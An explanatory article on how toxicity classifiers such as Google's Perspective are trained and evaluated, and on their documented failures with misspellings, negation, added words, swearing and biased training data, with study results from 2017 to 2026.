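# How Reliably Toxic Language Classifiers Handle Context and Altered Text

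## What a toxicity classifier does and how its errors are counted

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how rude, abusive or hateful a piece of text is, or simply labels it toxic or not toxic. News sites and forums use classifiers to find incoming comments that a moderator should review. AI developers use them to remove abuse from the text they train language models on, and social scientists use them to measure behaviour across millions of posts.

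The best-known classifier is Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw released it in February 2017, while testing it with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion, and much of the field uses that definition. More than 1,000 partners have used the service, in 18 languages, according to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives the service's final day as 31 December 2026.

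### From votes to a verdict

Whether a comment such as "You clearly can't read, you clown" is toxic is a matter of opinion, so the builders of a classifier start by collecting opinions. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) did this for the discussion pages of English Wikipedia in *Ex Machina*, as part of a collaboration that led to Perspective. They paid at least ten crowd workers per comment to judge whether it contained a personal attack. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only 0.9% were attacks by majority vote, which gives a classifier very few examples to learn from. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments from users blocked for personal attacks, posted around the time of the block, and 16.9% of these were attacks.

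Suppose seven of the ten workers call the clown comment an attack. The builders can record the majority vote, for a label of 1, or the share of votes, for a label of 0.7. Either way, this human label then serves as the correct answer. The majority label is simpler, but it treats a comment that six workers called an attack the same as one that all ten did.

Training then works by correction. The model produces a score *p* for the comment, a formula measures how far *p* lies from the label *y*, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap, over and over, across the whole collection. The usual formula, which Wulczyn and colleagues also used, is the cross-entropy:

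−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The formula is smallest when *p* equals *y*, whether *y* is 1 or 0.7. A model that learns from vote shares therefore estimates the fraction of readers who would object, while a model that learns from majority labels estimates the chance that most of them would. Wulczyn and colleagues found that training on vote shares worked better even for predicting the majority label. Their best model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random attack above a random harmless comment, rose from 95.9% to 96.6%. The gain is small, but it appeared in all four pairs of models they compared.

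Neither kind of score measures how bad a comment is. Rieder and Skop (2021) stress this about Perspective in *The fabrics of machine moderation*. Its score is an estimate of how likely a reader is to find the comment toxic, so a death threat and a playground insult can both get 0.95. It is also risky to assume that a score of 0.7 means seven in ten readers would find the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real comment section.

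A classifier's score has no effect until someone picks a threshold, the value above which a text counts as toxic. In the comment system described in Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, the default threshold is 0.8. If a comment scores higher, the system warns the writer and offers a chance to rephrase. If the new version still scores too high, the system holds it for a moderator. If the clown comment scores 0.7, the system publishes it immediately, but with a threshold of 0.6 it would warn the writer first. Jigsaw leaves these choices to its clients, though it advises against moderation without human involvement.

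### How the programs read text

The simplest classifier uses a word list and flags any text that contains an entry. If "idiot" is on the list, the classifier flags both "You are an idiot" and "I felt like an idiot". It misses insults that contain no listed word.

Later programs learned their lists from data. They count which words or short runs of characters occur in a comment. Training gives each one a weight, and the simplest programs add up the weights to get a score. Wulczyn and colleagues found that runs of one to five characters worked better than whole words in every comparison. They suspected this was because of spelling, since a misspelt insult still shares many short runs with the correct form.

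Neural networks such as Google's BERT split a text into word pieces, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary of common words and parts of words. Each piece becomes a list of numbers, which the network recomputes layer by layer based on the surrounding pieces. The "kill" in "kill the lights" can thus end up with different numbers from the "kill" in a threat. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) explain in *A New Generation of Perspective API* that misspellings and emoji fit a fixed vocabulary badly, so they dropped it for Perspective. Their network takes in raw bytes, the units in which computers store characters. It weighs blocks of one to four bytes at each position and learns in training which groupings are useful.

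An LLM judge is a general large language model, like those behind chatbots, that receives a comment along with an instruction in ordinary language. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), four commercial models received an instruction to answer 1 if a comment contained insults, hate speech, threats, harassment or harmful sarcasm, and 0 if it did not. The judge needs no labelled comments of its own, and anyone can change its definition of toxicity by rewriting the instruction. *Annotation of Positive vs Negative User Interactions for Social Sign Prediction* (2026) contains several versions of an instruction for spotting personal attacks, from a single line to a list of criteria. Two of the longer versions exclude attacks on third parties, so "he is an idiot" is a 0 under them, while the one-line version leaves that decision to the model.

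### Toxicity, offence, profanity and hate

What a classifier learns depends on what its builders asked raters to label, and researchers have used several overlapping but distinct categories. Profanity is swearing, whatever its aim, while offensive language is broader. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) counted a tweet as offensive if it contained profanity or an insult or threat against somebody. Of its 14,100 tweets, 4,640 were offensive: 2,507 targeted an individual, 1,152 a group, and 430 something else, such as an organisation, while 551 contained only untargeted swearing. In one of those 551, the writer complains, in capitals and with one swear word, about the worst experience of their life. Few people would leave a discussion over that, so it is hardly toxic by Jigsaw's definition.

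Hate speech is narrower than toxicity. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition of it as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another part of their identity. The same page notes that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. A calm sentence with no swear words can qualify, such as one saying that followers of some religion have no place in the country. Researchers call hate of this kind, expressed through stereotype, irony or code, implicit hate.

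Perspective returns separate scores for insult, profanity, threat and identity attack in addition to its main toxicity score. Researchers have often used the main score to write about hate speech, a practice Hartmann and colleagues criticise. The detectors for all these categories work in the same way, so "toxicity classifier" can refer to any of them when the difference does not matter.

### Counting the errors

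A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a toxic text that it lets through. If 5% of 10,000 comments are toxic, a classifier that catches 90% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest produces 475 false positives and 50 false negatives.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
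| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, in this example 450 of 500, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, 475 of 9,500, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, 450 of 925, or 49%, so more than half of the flagged comments are harmless. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one figure, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is closer to the lower of the two. Here it is 0.63.

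Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless when toxic text is this rare. The classifier in the table scores 94.75%, while a program that never flags anything scores 95%.

Precision also depends on how common toxic comments are. If they make up 1% of the 10,000 instead of 5%, a classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate flags 585 comments, 90 of them correctly, for a precision of 15%. If half the comments are toxic, precision is 95%. A good result on a test set with plenty of abuse is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier will do on a forum where abuse is rare. Abuse is rare on Wikipedia, and *Ex Machina* reports that at a threshold of 0.425 the classifier flagged only 0.34% of harmless comments there but had a precision of 0.63, so more than a third of its flags were wrong.

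Raising the threshold generally produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425 because the two errors were equally numerous there and cancelled out, which gave a sound estimate of how many attacks Wikipedia had. This balance is useful to researchers who want the total, but it doesn't help people whose harmless comments are flagged.

Many studies report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for toxic texts and the F1 for harmless ones. This average can hide a much lower score on toxic texts. The best network that Zampieri and colleagues tested had a macro-F1 of 0.80, but its F1 was 0.90 on inoffensive tweets and only 0.70 on offensive ones, and it missed 37% of the offensive tweets.

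### Two demands on a robust classifier

These figures usually come from test texts that resemble the training texts, because researchers tend to draw both from one collection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued that such tests often overestimate how well a language program works. To address this, they borrowed a method from software engineering, in which testers change the input in a known way and check whether the output responds as it should. Some of the changes, such as adding a typing error, should leave the program's verdict the same, while others should shift it in a known direction.

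A toxicity classifier must keep its verdict when an edit preserves the meaning readers take from a text, and change it when an edit such as adding "not" to an insult alters that meaning. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, found that Perspective failed at both on a sentence that called people who doubt climate change idiots. The original had a toxicity score of 84%, which fell to 20% when the insult was misspelt and to 73% when it was negated. At a threshold of 70%, the classifier would miss the misspelt insult and wrongly flag the negated one.

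A toxicity classifier should keep its decision when a word is misspelled and change it when an added "not" changes the correct label. Either demand is easy to meet alone. A classifier that gives every text the same score is unaffected by misspellings, but it is also unaffected by "not". Researchers therefore need two kinds of test item. An adversarial example changes the classifier's decision while the correct label stays the same. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes the other kind, the contrast set, in which experts edit a text slightly so that the correct label changes, then check whether the classifier's decision changes too.

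The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. Hosseini and colleagues listed it among the possible remedies in 2017 but doubted that anyone could cover every variant of every word. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that defences that teach image classifiers to ignore small changes can also make them ignore small changes that, to human eyes, turn the image into something else. The result may not carry over fully to text, but a classifier that has learned to ignore one extra word could also ignore an added "not".

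### When the text is not enough

The right verdict sometimes depends on context as well as on the words themselves, and neither demand accounts for this. For example, "Nobody wants to see that" is a joke under a photograph of a burnt lasagne but an attack under a photograph of two men kissing. The verdict may also depend on the parent comment (the one the writer is replying to) or on who is speaking. Members of a group may use a slur among themselves as a friendly word (a reclaimed slur), and people who oppose hate often quote hateful language to answer it (counter-speech).

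A classifier that receives only the text must give the same comment the same score under both photographs. If one in ten readers objects to it under the lasagne and eight in ten object under the kiss, and the two settings are equally common, training on vote shares will move the score towards 0.45, which is wrong for both. More examples of the same kind will not help, because the input does not include the photograph.

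Wulczyn and colleagues deliberately left out context because a model that needs only the text is easy for outsiders to probe and can run on sites other than Wikipedia. Perspective also scores comments without context, and Rieder and Skop report that its raters judged each comment without the surrounding conversation, so both the scores and the labels lack context. This can change the labels. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that raters who saw the context judged a higher proportion of comments toxic. An LLM judge can be given the missing facts in its instructions, and the study of Balkan languages tried this by adding a short description of the video under which each comment had appeared.

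## 2017 and 2018: misspellings, negations and single curse words change the score

On 23 February 2017 Jigsaw opened a web page where anyone could type a sentence and see its Perspective score. Hosseini and three colleagues, all electrical engineers at the University of Washington, tested it the next day and had a paper online by 27 February, according to the university. Without access to the model or its training data, they took nine insulting sentences that the page gave as examples, on climate change, Brexit and the American election, changed a few words in each, and checked the new scores.

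The researchers made two altered versions of each sentence. In one, they misspelt the insulting words or broke them up with stray dots or spaces, so that a reader would still see the insult. In the other, they negated the insult, usually with a "not". The mean score was 85% for the originals, 14% for the misspelt versions and 76% for the negated ones. Misspelling therefore lowered the mean score by about 72 points although it kept the meaning, while negation lowered it by only 9 although it reversed the meaning. No misspelt sentence scored above 20% and no negated one scored below 65%, so any threshold between those scores misclassifies all eighteen altered sentences.

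The test used only nine sentences from a demonstration page on one day, and the misspellings were not a random sample. Hosseini and colleagues had in mind an attacker who keeps trying edits until the score drops, and they noted that Perspective handled random misspellings of the same insults somewhat better. The 14% therefore shows how far the score can fall when someone is trying to lower it, and an ordinary typing error would probably lower it less. Nobody rated the edited sentences, either. "They are not stupid and ignorant with no class" is an odd sentence, and some readers might still take it as an insult. That could justify part of the 76%, but hardly a score five times as high as the one for the misspelt insults.

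In a larger follow-up, *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) used a program to generate 2,000 randomly misspelt variants of each of the 24 example comments that scored above 60%. Half the variants were lightly altered and half heavily. The average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments with light alteration and for 22 with heavy alteration. Because the edits were random, these drops didn't depend on searching for a misspelling that worked. However, even the light setting changed more letters than a careless typist would, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary typing errors.

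They also tested a filter that searched each comment for near-matches to a list of toxic terms and restored the normal spelling before passing the text to Perspective. This brought the average score back to within 0.03 of the original for 21 of the 24 comments at the light setting and 20 at the heavy one, but roughly doubled the processing time. However, the list came from the same 24 comments, so it included every word the filter needed, which no list on a real forum would.

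For negations, the filter deleted phrases such as "not idiots". The sentence "If they voted for Hilary they are NOT idiots" scored 86%. It scored 25% without its last two words and 24% with "clever" in their place, so most of the original score came from the word "idiots", even though the sentence denied the insult.

Jigsaw did not dispute this. According to Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017), its product manager CJ Adams replied that Perspective could detect only "patterns that are similar to examples of toxicity" it had already encountered. The website of Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, also warned that the model would flag harmless comments resembling toxic ones. In the BBC's *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos*, the computer scientist Pete Burnap predicted that Jigsaw would add such altered texts to its training data.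 Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano found that between February and September 2017 the scores of the original insults rose and those of the negated versions fell, although the negated versions still scored above 50%.

### Seven classifiers and six kinds of edit

Outsiders could see Perspective's scores but not the reasons for them. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by rebuilding seven hate and abuse classifiers from earlier papers. Two, from the Wikipedia study by Wulczyn and colleagues, took short runs of characters as input. The other five took whole words and were trained on tweets; one was a simple weighted sum and four were neural networks.

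The researchers then ran six automatic edits on the hateful texts in each test set and left the harmless texts alone. Two edits changed words by swapping inner letters or replacing letters with numbers. Two changed word boundaries by inserting or deleting spaces. The last two added 10 to 50 unrelated words at the end, either common English words or words typical of the harmless training texts.

The table gives the F1 for the hateful texts, averaged over the two character-based and the five word-based classifiers. "Retrained" means after adversarial training, which doubled the training set.

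| Edit | Character-based | Character-based, retrained | Word-based | Word-based, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.62 | – |
| Letters swapped | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Numbers for letters | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Spaces deleted | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Common words added | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Harmless-class words added | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

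Every word-based classifier failed almost completely under at least one edit, while neither character-based classifier did. Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that using characters was the best protection they had found. The character-based classifiers were also trained on different data, with longer texts and a different kind of abuse, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of using characters. But the pattern across edits fits how the classifiers process text. For instance, inserting spaces cut the word-based classifiers' average score by more than half and didn't affect the character-based ones.

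Retraining worked better when the edit was more predictable. The number edit always replaces a given letter with the same number, so altered words looked the same in training and testing, and retraining recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Swapping letters can produce many forms of one word, and retraining recovered only part of it. When the spaces are removed, a word-based classifier treats the whole comment as a single word, so retraining can help only if exactly the same comment appears again.

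Retraining one classifier to handle added words made it less accurate on tweets containing them. The classifier sorted tweets into three classes (hateful, offensive and neither). Before retraining, added words lowered its F1 only slightly, from 0.50 to between 0.45 and 0.48. After retraining, its F1 was 0.44 when common words were added and 0.30 when the added words were typical of the harmless class. The researchers attributed this to an imbalance in the training data, where most tweets were offensive but not hateful.

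They also tested a spell-checker, which Hosseini and colleagues had suggested while warning that it might cause more false alarms. It raised the average F1 on text with swapped letters from 0.58 to 0.68 for the character-based classifiers and from 0.30 to 0.50 for the word-based ones. The gains varied widely. One network rose from 0.27 to 0.68, while another of the same design, trained on a smaller collection, rose only from 0.23 to 0.43.

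Gröndahl and colleagues then retested Perspective on the nine sentences from 2017. The misspelled versions, which had averaged 14%, now averaged 72% and ranged from 38% to 94%, so Jigsaw had evidently updated the model. The researchers also combined two of their own edits, deleting the spaces and adding one friendly word. All nine scores fell to 37% or lower, within the range that Perspective labelled as unlikely to be toxic.

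Eight of those nine scores were either 35% or 37%, although the original sentences had little in common beyond being insults. Hosseini and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2017, when most misspelt and random words scored 34%. Perspective seems to have given a default score to text in which it recognised nothing, including these edited sentences. Removing spaces is a less clear example of an edit that preserves meaning than doubling a letter, because people need some effort to read the result and no raters judged these versions.

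### What one curse word does

The same study includes a smaller test in the opposite direction. Gröndahl and colleagues added a common English curse word to five sentences that were not hateful and recorded Perspective's score before and after. In the table, F stands for the curse word.

| Original | Altered | Score before | Score after | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are great | You are F great | 0.03 | 0.82 | +5.0 |
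| I love you | I F love you | 0.02 | 0.77 | +5.1 |
| I am so tired | I am F tired | 0.06 | 0.85 | +4.5 |
| Food is amazing | Food is F amazing | 0.02 | 0.68 | +4.6 |
| Oh damn! | Oh F! | 0.64 | 0.96 | +2.6 |

At a threshold of 0.8, "You are F great" and "I am F tired" would both trigger a warning. Many people would find these sentences coarse, but they don't attack anyone.

The last column, which is not in the paper, converts each score *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a score of 0.82 has 1.5, and a score of 0.03 has −3.5. The simplest learned classifiers add up word weights to get the log-odds of the score. If Perspective worked this way, the curse word should add about the same amount to the log-odds of any sentence.

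In the first four rows it does, with additions between 4.5 and 5.1. In "I am so tired" the curse word replaces "so", which presumably carries little weight. In "Oh damn!" it replaces "damn", itself a mild swear word, so the score should change by the difference between the two words' weights. An increase of 2.6 would give "damn" a weight of about 2 to 2.5, which is plausible, although nobody measured that word separately.

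This evidence is only suggestive. The first four sentences all start between 0.02 and 0.06, so a model that gave a score near 0.8 to any short sentence containing this word would produce much the same table. Rounding also adds error, since a score printed as 0.02 could be 0.015 or 0.025, which shifts the log-odds by up to 0.3. And the scores are uncalibrated, so their log-odds need not match any total inside the model.

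In seven of the nine 2017 sentences, Hosseini and colleagues' only change was to add one "not". This lowered the log-odds by 0.5 to 0.8 every time, whichever insult it negated. In the six sentences where they misspelt or broke up a single word, the log-odds fell by 2.9 to 5.7. "Not" thus behaved like a non-toxic word with a small weight of its own.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose that in the climate-change sentence from 2017, "idiot" adds 3.1, "not" subtracts 0.7, and the rest of the sentence comes to −1.4. The original then totals 1.7, which converts to a score of 85%. If a misspelling makes "idiot" unrecognisable, the total falls to −1.4 and the score to 20%. If the writer adds "not" to the original instead, the total is 1.0 and the score is 73%. All three scores are within a percentage point of the measured ones. The example shows how simply adding word weights can produce both errors,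 although the close match is expected because the three weights were chosen to fit the three scores.

No choice of weights would make this rule handle negation. The weight of "not" would have to be negative to roughly cancel "idiot" in "not an idiot", but positive to make "not clever" score as an insult, because "clever" adds nothing. A classifier can handle some negations by giving weights to pairs of words, such as "not idiots", but then it needs enough training examples of each pair.

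Misspellings cause trouble at an earlier step. A word-based classifier has a fixed vocabulary and replaces every word outside it with the same placeholder, the unknown token. A misspelt insult, a rare surname and a technical term all become this token and share its weight. The weight is learned from the training texts, so if unknown words appeared mostly in harmless ones, the token will count as evidence that a text is harmless.

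Gröndahl and colleagues tested five classifiers on tweets that were offensive but not hateful, to see which would wrongly call them hate. Four labelled only 23% to 40% of the tweets correctly, while the fifth, a network they had rebuilt, got 89% right. This network had a very small vocabulary. On average, more than 40% of the words in each tweet were unknown to it, and it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless text. This association explains both its apparent success at telling offence from hate and its weakness against misspellings.

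A character-based classifier still recognises parts of a misspelt insult, so misspelling hurts it less. It has no such advantage against dilution, which means leaving the insult intact and adding harmless words around it. If each of 30 extra words has a weight of −0.1, together they subtract 3, about as much as "idiot" added. In the first table, dilution hurt the character-based classifiers more than any other edit.

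Gröndahl and colleagues considered dilution a basic flaw in treating hate speech detection as classification. A classifier weighs the hateful material in a text against the rest, but a comment that contains hate is hateful however much friendly text surrounds it. Spammers had exploited the same weakness years earlier by padding messages with words from legitimate email.

The researchers suggested returning to methods that look only for signs of hate. Padding doesn't affect these methods, but it is hard to decide what counts as a sign. If the curse word in "You are F great" counts, the method flags every friendly use of it, so the researchers also recommended experiments that disregard curse words standing alone. That leaves only expressions that are hateful wherever they occur, and there may not be many.

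Even in 2018, Perspective probably did more than add up word weights. *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection* (Noever, 2018) describes it as a convolutional network, which looks for patterns across a few neighbouring words. Noever tested several versions of a sentence in which Twitter's chief executive admitted that the company "sucked" at dealing with abuse and trolls. The original scored 0.77. Negating both uses of the word lowered the score to 0.64, which Noever took as a sign that the model used some word combinations. A version without the word, and with a promise to improve, scored 0.35. Replacing "abuse and trolls" with "fame and fortune" then lowered the score to 0.06, so mentioning abuse had itself raised the score.

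Noever also submitted the original sentence written twice in a row, and the score rose only from 0.77 to 0.82. If Perspective simply summed the evidence, the repetition would at least double the log-odds and raise the score to 0.92 or more. Convolutional networks often keep only the strongest match for each pattern, which would explain the smaller rise. Summing evidence therefore describes the simplest classifiers exactly, but Perspective only roughly.

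Neural networks may rely more on individual words and short phrases than their design suggests. When Gröndahl and colleagues trained four classifier designs on the same collections, the simple ones did about as well as the neural networks, though no classifier worked well on a collection other than its own. From the similar performance, they inferred that the networks had learned little beyond which words and short phrases were present. Noever's results with Wikipedia comments are consistent with that inference. Among 28 features of a comment, including its punctuation, capital letters and emotional tone, the number of words from a list of bad words best predicted its label.

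### Swearing after the rebuild

By 2022 Jigsaw had replaced the older model with the network that reads raw bytes. Lees and colleagues cited the attack by Hosseini and colleagues and reported better results on disguised words, though they described the work as ongoing. Reading bytes removes the problem of unknown words, but there is no obvious reason it should change how much weight the program gives a curse word it could already read.

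Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested the rebuilt Perspective with SASS, a benchmark of 250 short English texts that they wrote to expose its weaknesses. Most of the texts are toxic but contain no rude words. One category consists of 25 harmless texts that Perspective was likely to flag, 18 of which include a swear word, for example to congratulate someone or celebrate a new job. Perspective scored all 18 above 50%. Its scores for the whole category averaged 81%, while the three researchers' own ratings averaged 5%.

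They gave the same texts to GPT-3, a general language model OpenAI released in 2020, and asked whether each was toxic. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 flagged 6 of the 18. With one worked example it flagged 4, and with two it flagged 15. Neither example contained a swear word.

The two better results mean little because GPT-3 flagged few texts of any kind in those settings. It flagged 19% of the benchmark's toxic texts when given only the question and 11% when given one example. With two examples it flagged 52%, but it also produced more false positives on swearing and flagged 28% of the texts in a neutral control category.

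SASS does not measure how often Perspective flags harmless swearing in real comments. The researchers wrote the texts and supplied the human ratings themselves, and they tested 15 of the 25 texts in each category on Perspective before including them. Perspective's failure on all 18 texts chosen this way confirms little more than that the error from 2018 survived the rebuild. Flagging such swearing may not always be an error, either. Piedras and colleagues concede that some people may find swearing itself toxic, and a moderator of a children's forum might want "You are F great" flagged. But Perspective has a separate profanity score for that purpose, so a toxicity score that does the same thing is harder to defend.

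Later language models have the same tendency. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models from five companies on 30,000 news-site comments that human raters had judged harmless. Every model wrongly flagged a larger share of the comments with offensive terms than of those without. However, in a closer analysis of GPT-4o, roughly half of the false positives contained no such term. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that false positives from LLM judges also rose with the number of times a comment used "you" or "your".

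### Negation in 2026

Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) ran a larger test of negation in *Not-in-Perspective*. They used Perspective and a profanity filter to find the most toxic words in comments from two Jigsaw test sets, then put "not" in front of those words. This gave 382 negated comments from one set and 418 from the other. With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective classed only 0.3% of them as harmless.

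They also reran the nine sentences from 2017. The negated climate-change sentence scored 80%, up from 73% in 2017. The original sentence, without the "not", rose even more, from 84% to 95%. Adding "not" therefore lowered the score by 1.6 in log-odds, compared with 0.7 in 2017. The model had apparently become more sensitive to negation, but it also scored the insult itself higher, and it still wrongly rated the negated sentence as toxic. The paper's web references date from April 2022, so the version of Perspective it describes may be several years older than the paper.

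The proposed repair leaves Perspective as it is and adds a layer of rules around it. A grammar program divides the comment into segments that a "not" applies to and segments that it doesn't, and Perspective scores each one separately. If a negated segment scores above 0.5, the rule replaces its score *s* with 1 − *s*. The final score is the average over all segments, weighted by their number of words:

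score = Σ (*nᵢ* / *N*) · *tᵢ*

Here *nᵢ* is the number of words in segment *i*, *N* is the number in the whole comment, and *tᵢ* is the segment's score after any inversion. In the climate-change sentence, "not an idiot" scores 0.93, which is inverted to 0.07. "Not changing" scores 0.03 and is not inverted, because that would give a harmless phrase a high toxicity score. The whole sentence scores about 0.11.

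This rule raised the share of negated comments classed as harmless from 0.3% to 82% on the first set and 87% on the second. A variant that estimates each segment's influence by querying Perspective repeatedly did about as well, at 84% and 86%. Alexiou and Mertoguno also tried replacing negated words with their antonyms, but this reached at most 42%, partly because a thesaurus has no antonyms for many swear words.

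These percentages give little indication of whether the repair would help a moderator. Every comment in the test is negated and assumed to be harmless, so a program that never flags anything would score 100%. The test includes no comments labeled toxic, so it can't show whether the rule would cause toxic comments to be missed. No raters confirmed that the negated comments are harmless, and some probably aren't. Alexiou and Mertoguno point out that a comment with several insults can stay highly toxic when only some of them are negated, so the 0.3% may be somewhat unfair to Perspective.

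The weighted averaging is also a problem, because it causes most of the drop from 0.80 in the climate-change example. It spreads a three-word insult over a long sentence, which brings the score down to 0.20, well below the threshold, without any inversion. The treatment of "not" accounts for only the rest of the drop. Gröndahl and colleagues warned about this dilution, and here the fix causes it. A long comment with a real insult in one short segment and an innocent "not" elsewhere could get a low score in the same way. Alexiou and Mertoguno also tested inversion without the weighting, and it classed only 58% and 59% of the comments as harmless.

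Much larger models still mishandle negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked recent language models factual questions with and without a "not", such as which city is not the capital of Spain. The models gave the same answer to both versions in 37% to 71% of cases. The questions did not involve toxicity, and a model that fails on them might still recognise that "not an idiot" is not an insult. The researchers also trained models to shift their preferences further under negation when the models were more confident of the original answer. This reduced the failures and harmed general ability less than ordinary retraining did.

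## 2017 to 2020: how training data taught classifiers to judge by vocabulary

When a classifier gives a word a large weight, that word usually separated toxic from harmless texts in the training data. Whether it does so in other texts depends on how the builders gathered the data. Random samples from Twitter or Wikipedia contain little abuse. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive. Builders therefore search for abusive texts, and a classifier can learn to associate abuse with features of the places they searched.

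### Tweets found with a list of hate terms

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They collected the timelines of the 33,458 users they found and drew about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least three crowd workers sorted each tweet into hate speech, offensive language or neither. The researchers defined hate speech for the workers as language that expresses hatred towards a group or aims to insult or humiliate its members, and told them that a word, however offensive, does not necessarily make a tweet hateful.

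By majority vote, only 5% of the tweets were hate speech, while 76% were merely offensive and about 17% were neither, so the list alone was a very poor detector of hate speech. Nearly all the hate speech in the sample contains a listed term, so a model trained on it has little chance to learn what hate speech looks like without one. It can mainly learn which listed terms go with which label.

Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier that adds up weights, mostly for words and short phrases. It learned to treat the harshest racist and homophobic slurs as signs of hate and sexist terms as signs of only offensive language, because the raters had labelled the tweets that way. The tweets it most confidently classified as harmless contained words such as "charlie" and "bird". Those tweets were in the sample only because Hatebase lists both words as slurs, though people rarely use them that way.

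The classifier's overall F1 was 0.90, but for hate speech its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. It mislabeled only about 5% of the offensive tweets as hateful, but the sample contained 19,190 offensive tweets and 1,430 hateful ones. This produced about 960 false positives, more than the roughly 870 hateful tweets it identified correctly.

The classifier's mistakes depended on the words a tweet contained. One tweet claimed that only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had a right to live in the United States, but it contained no slur, and the classifier labelled it neither hateful nor offensive. A gay man's tweet praising the casting of an openly queer actor was harmless, but the classifier failed to recognise this. It also mistook some rap lyrics and everyday talk for hate speech when they contained several slurs.

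Some raters also seem to have judged tweets by their vocabulary, despite their instructions. They labelled as hate speech a tweet that asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist 'redskins'", although it used the slur to object to it. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the raters had skimmed such tweets and picked out particular words.

### Football as a sign of abuse

When posts are collected by searching for topics, a classifier can learn to treat ordinary words as signs of abuse. Wiegand and colleagues examined six collections, three close to random samples and three whose builders had looked where they expected abuse. They merged all kinds of abuse into one class and trained the same simple classifier on each collection. For each one, the table gives the classifier's macro-F1 and the share of abusive posts that contain a word from a list of abusive words.

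| Collection | Sampling | Abusive posts with a listed word | F1 on its own data | F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Near-random | 77% | 0.88 | 0.60–0.86 |
| General tweets | Near-random | 76% | 0.87 | 0.61–0.85 |
| Mixed sources | Near-random | 65% | 0.83 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Mixed sources | Focused | 51% | 0.72 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Tweets on sexism and racism | Focused | 44% | 0.81 | 0.53–0.62 |
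| Facebook posts | Focused | 33% | 0.70 | 0.56–0.69 |

Abuse should be harder to detect when it contains no abusive words, and classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset do mostly score lower when more of its abuse is of this kind. The exception is Waseem and Hovy's 2016 set of tweets on sexism and racism, at that time the most widely used collection in the field. More than half of its abusive tweets contain no word from the list of abusive terms, yet the classifier scored 0.81.

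To find out why, Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in the collection by pointwise mutual information. For a word *w*, this is

log [ *P*(*w*, abuse) / (*P*(*w*) · *P*(abuse)) ]

The score is high when *w* appears in abusive posts far more often than chance would explain. In the general tweets, the ten highest-scoring words were insults, slurs and swear words. In Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". Many of those tweets were about whether women should commentate on football, a subject that attracted sexist remarks, and the collection had few other tweets about sport to balance them.

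The researchers then ran the classifier on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. Removing 25 such topic words from the collection lowered the classifier's F1 score on that collection from 0.80 to 0.75, and the researchers expected that more biased words remained.

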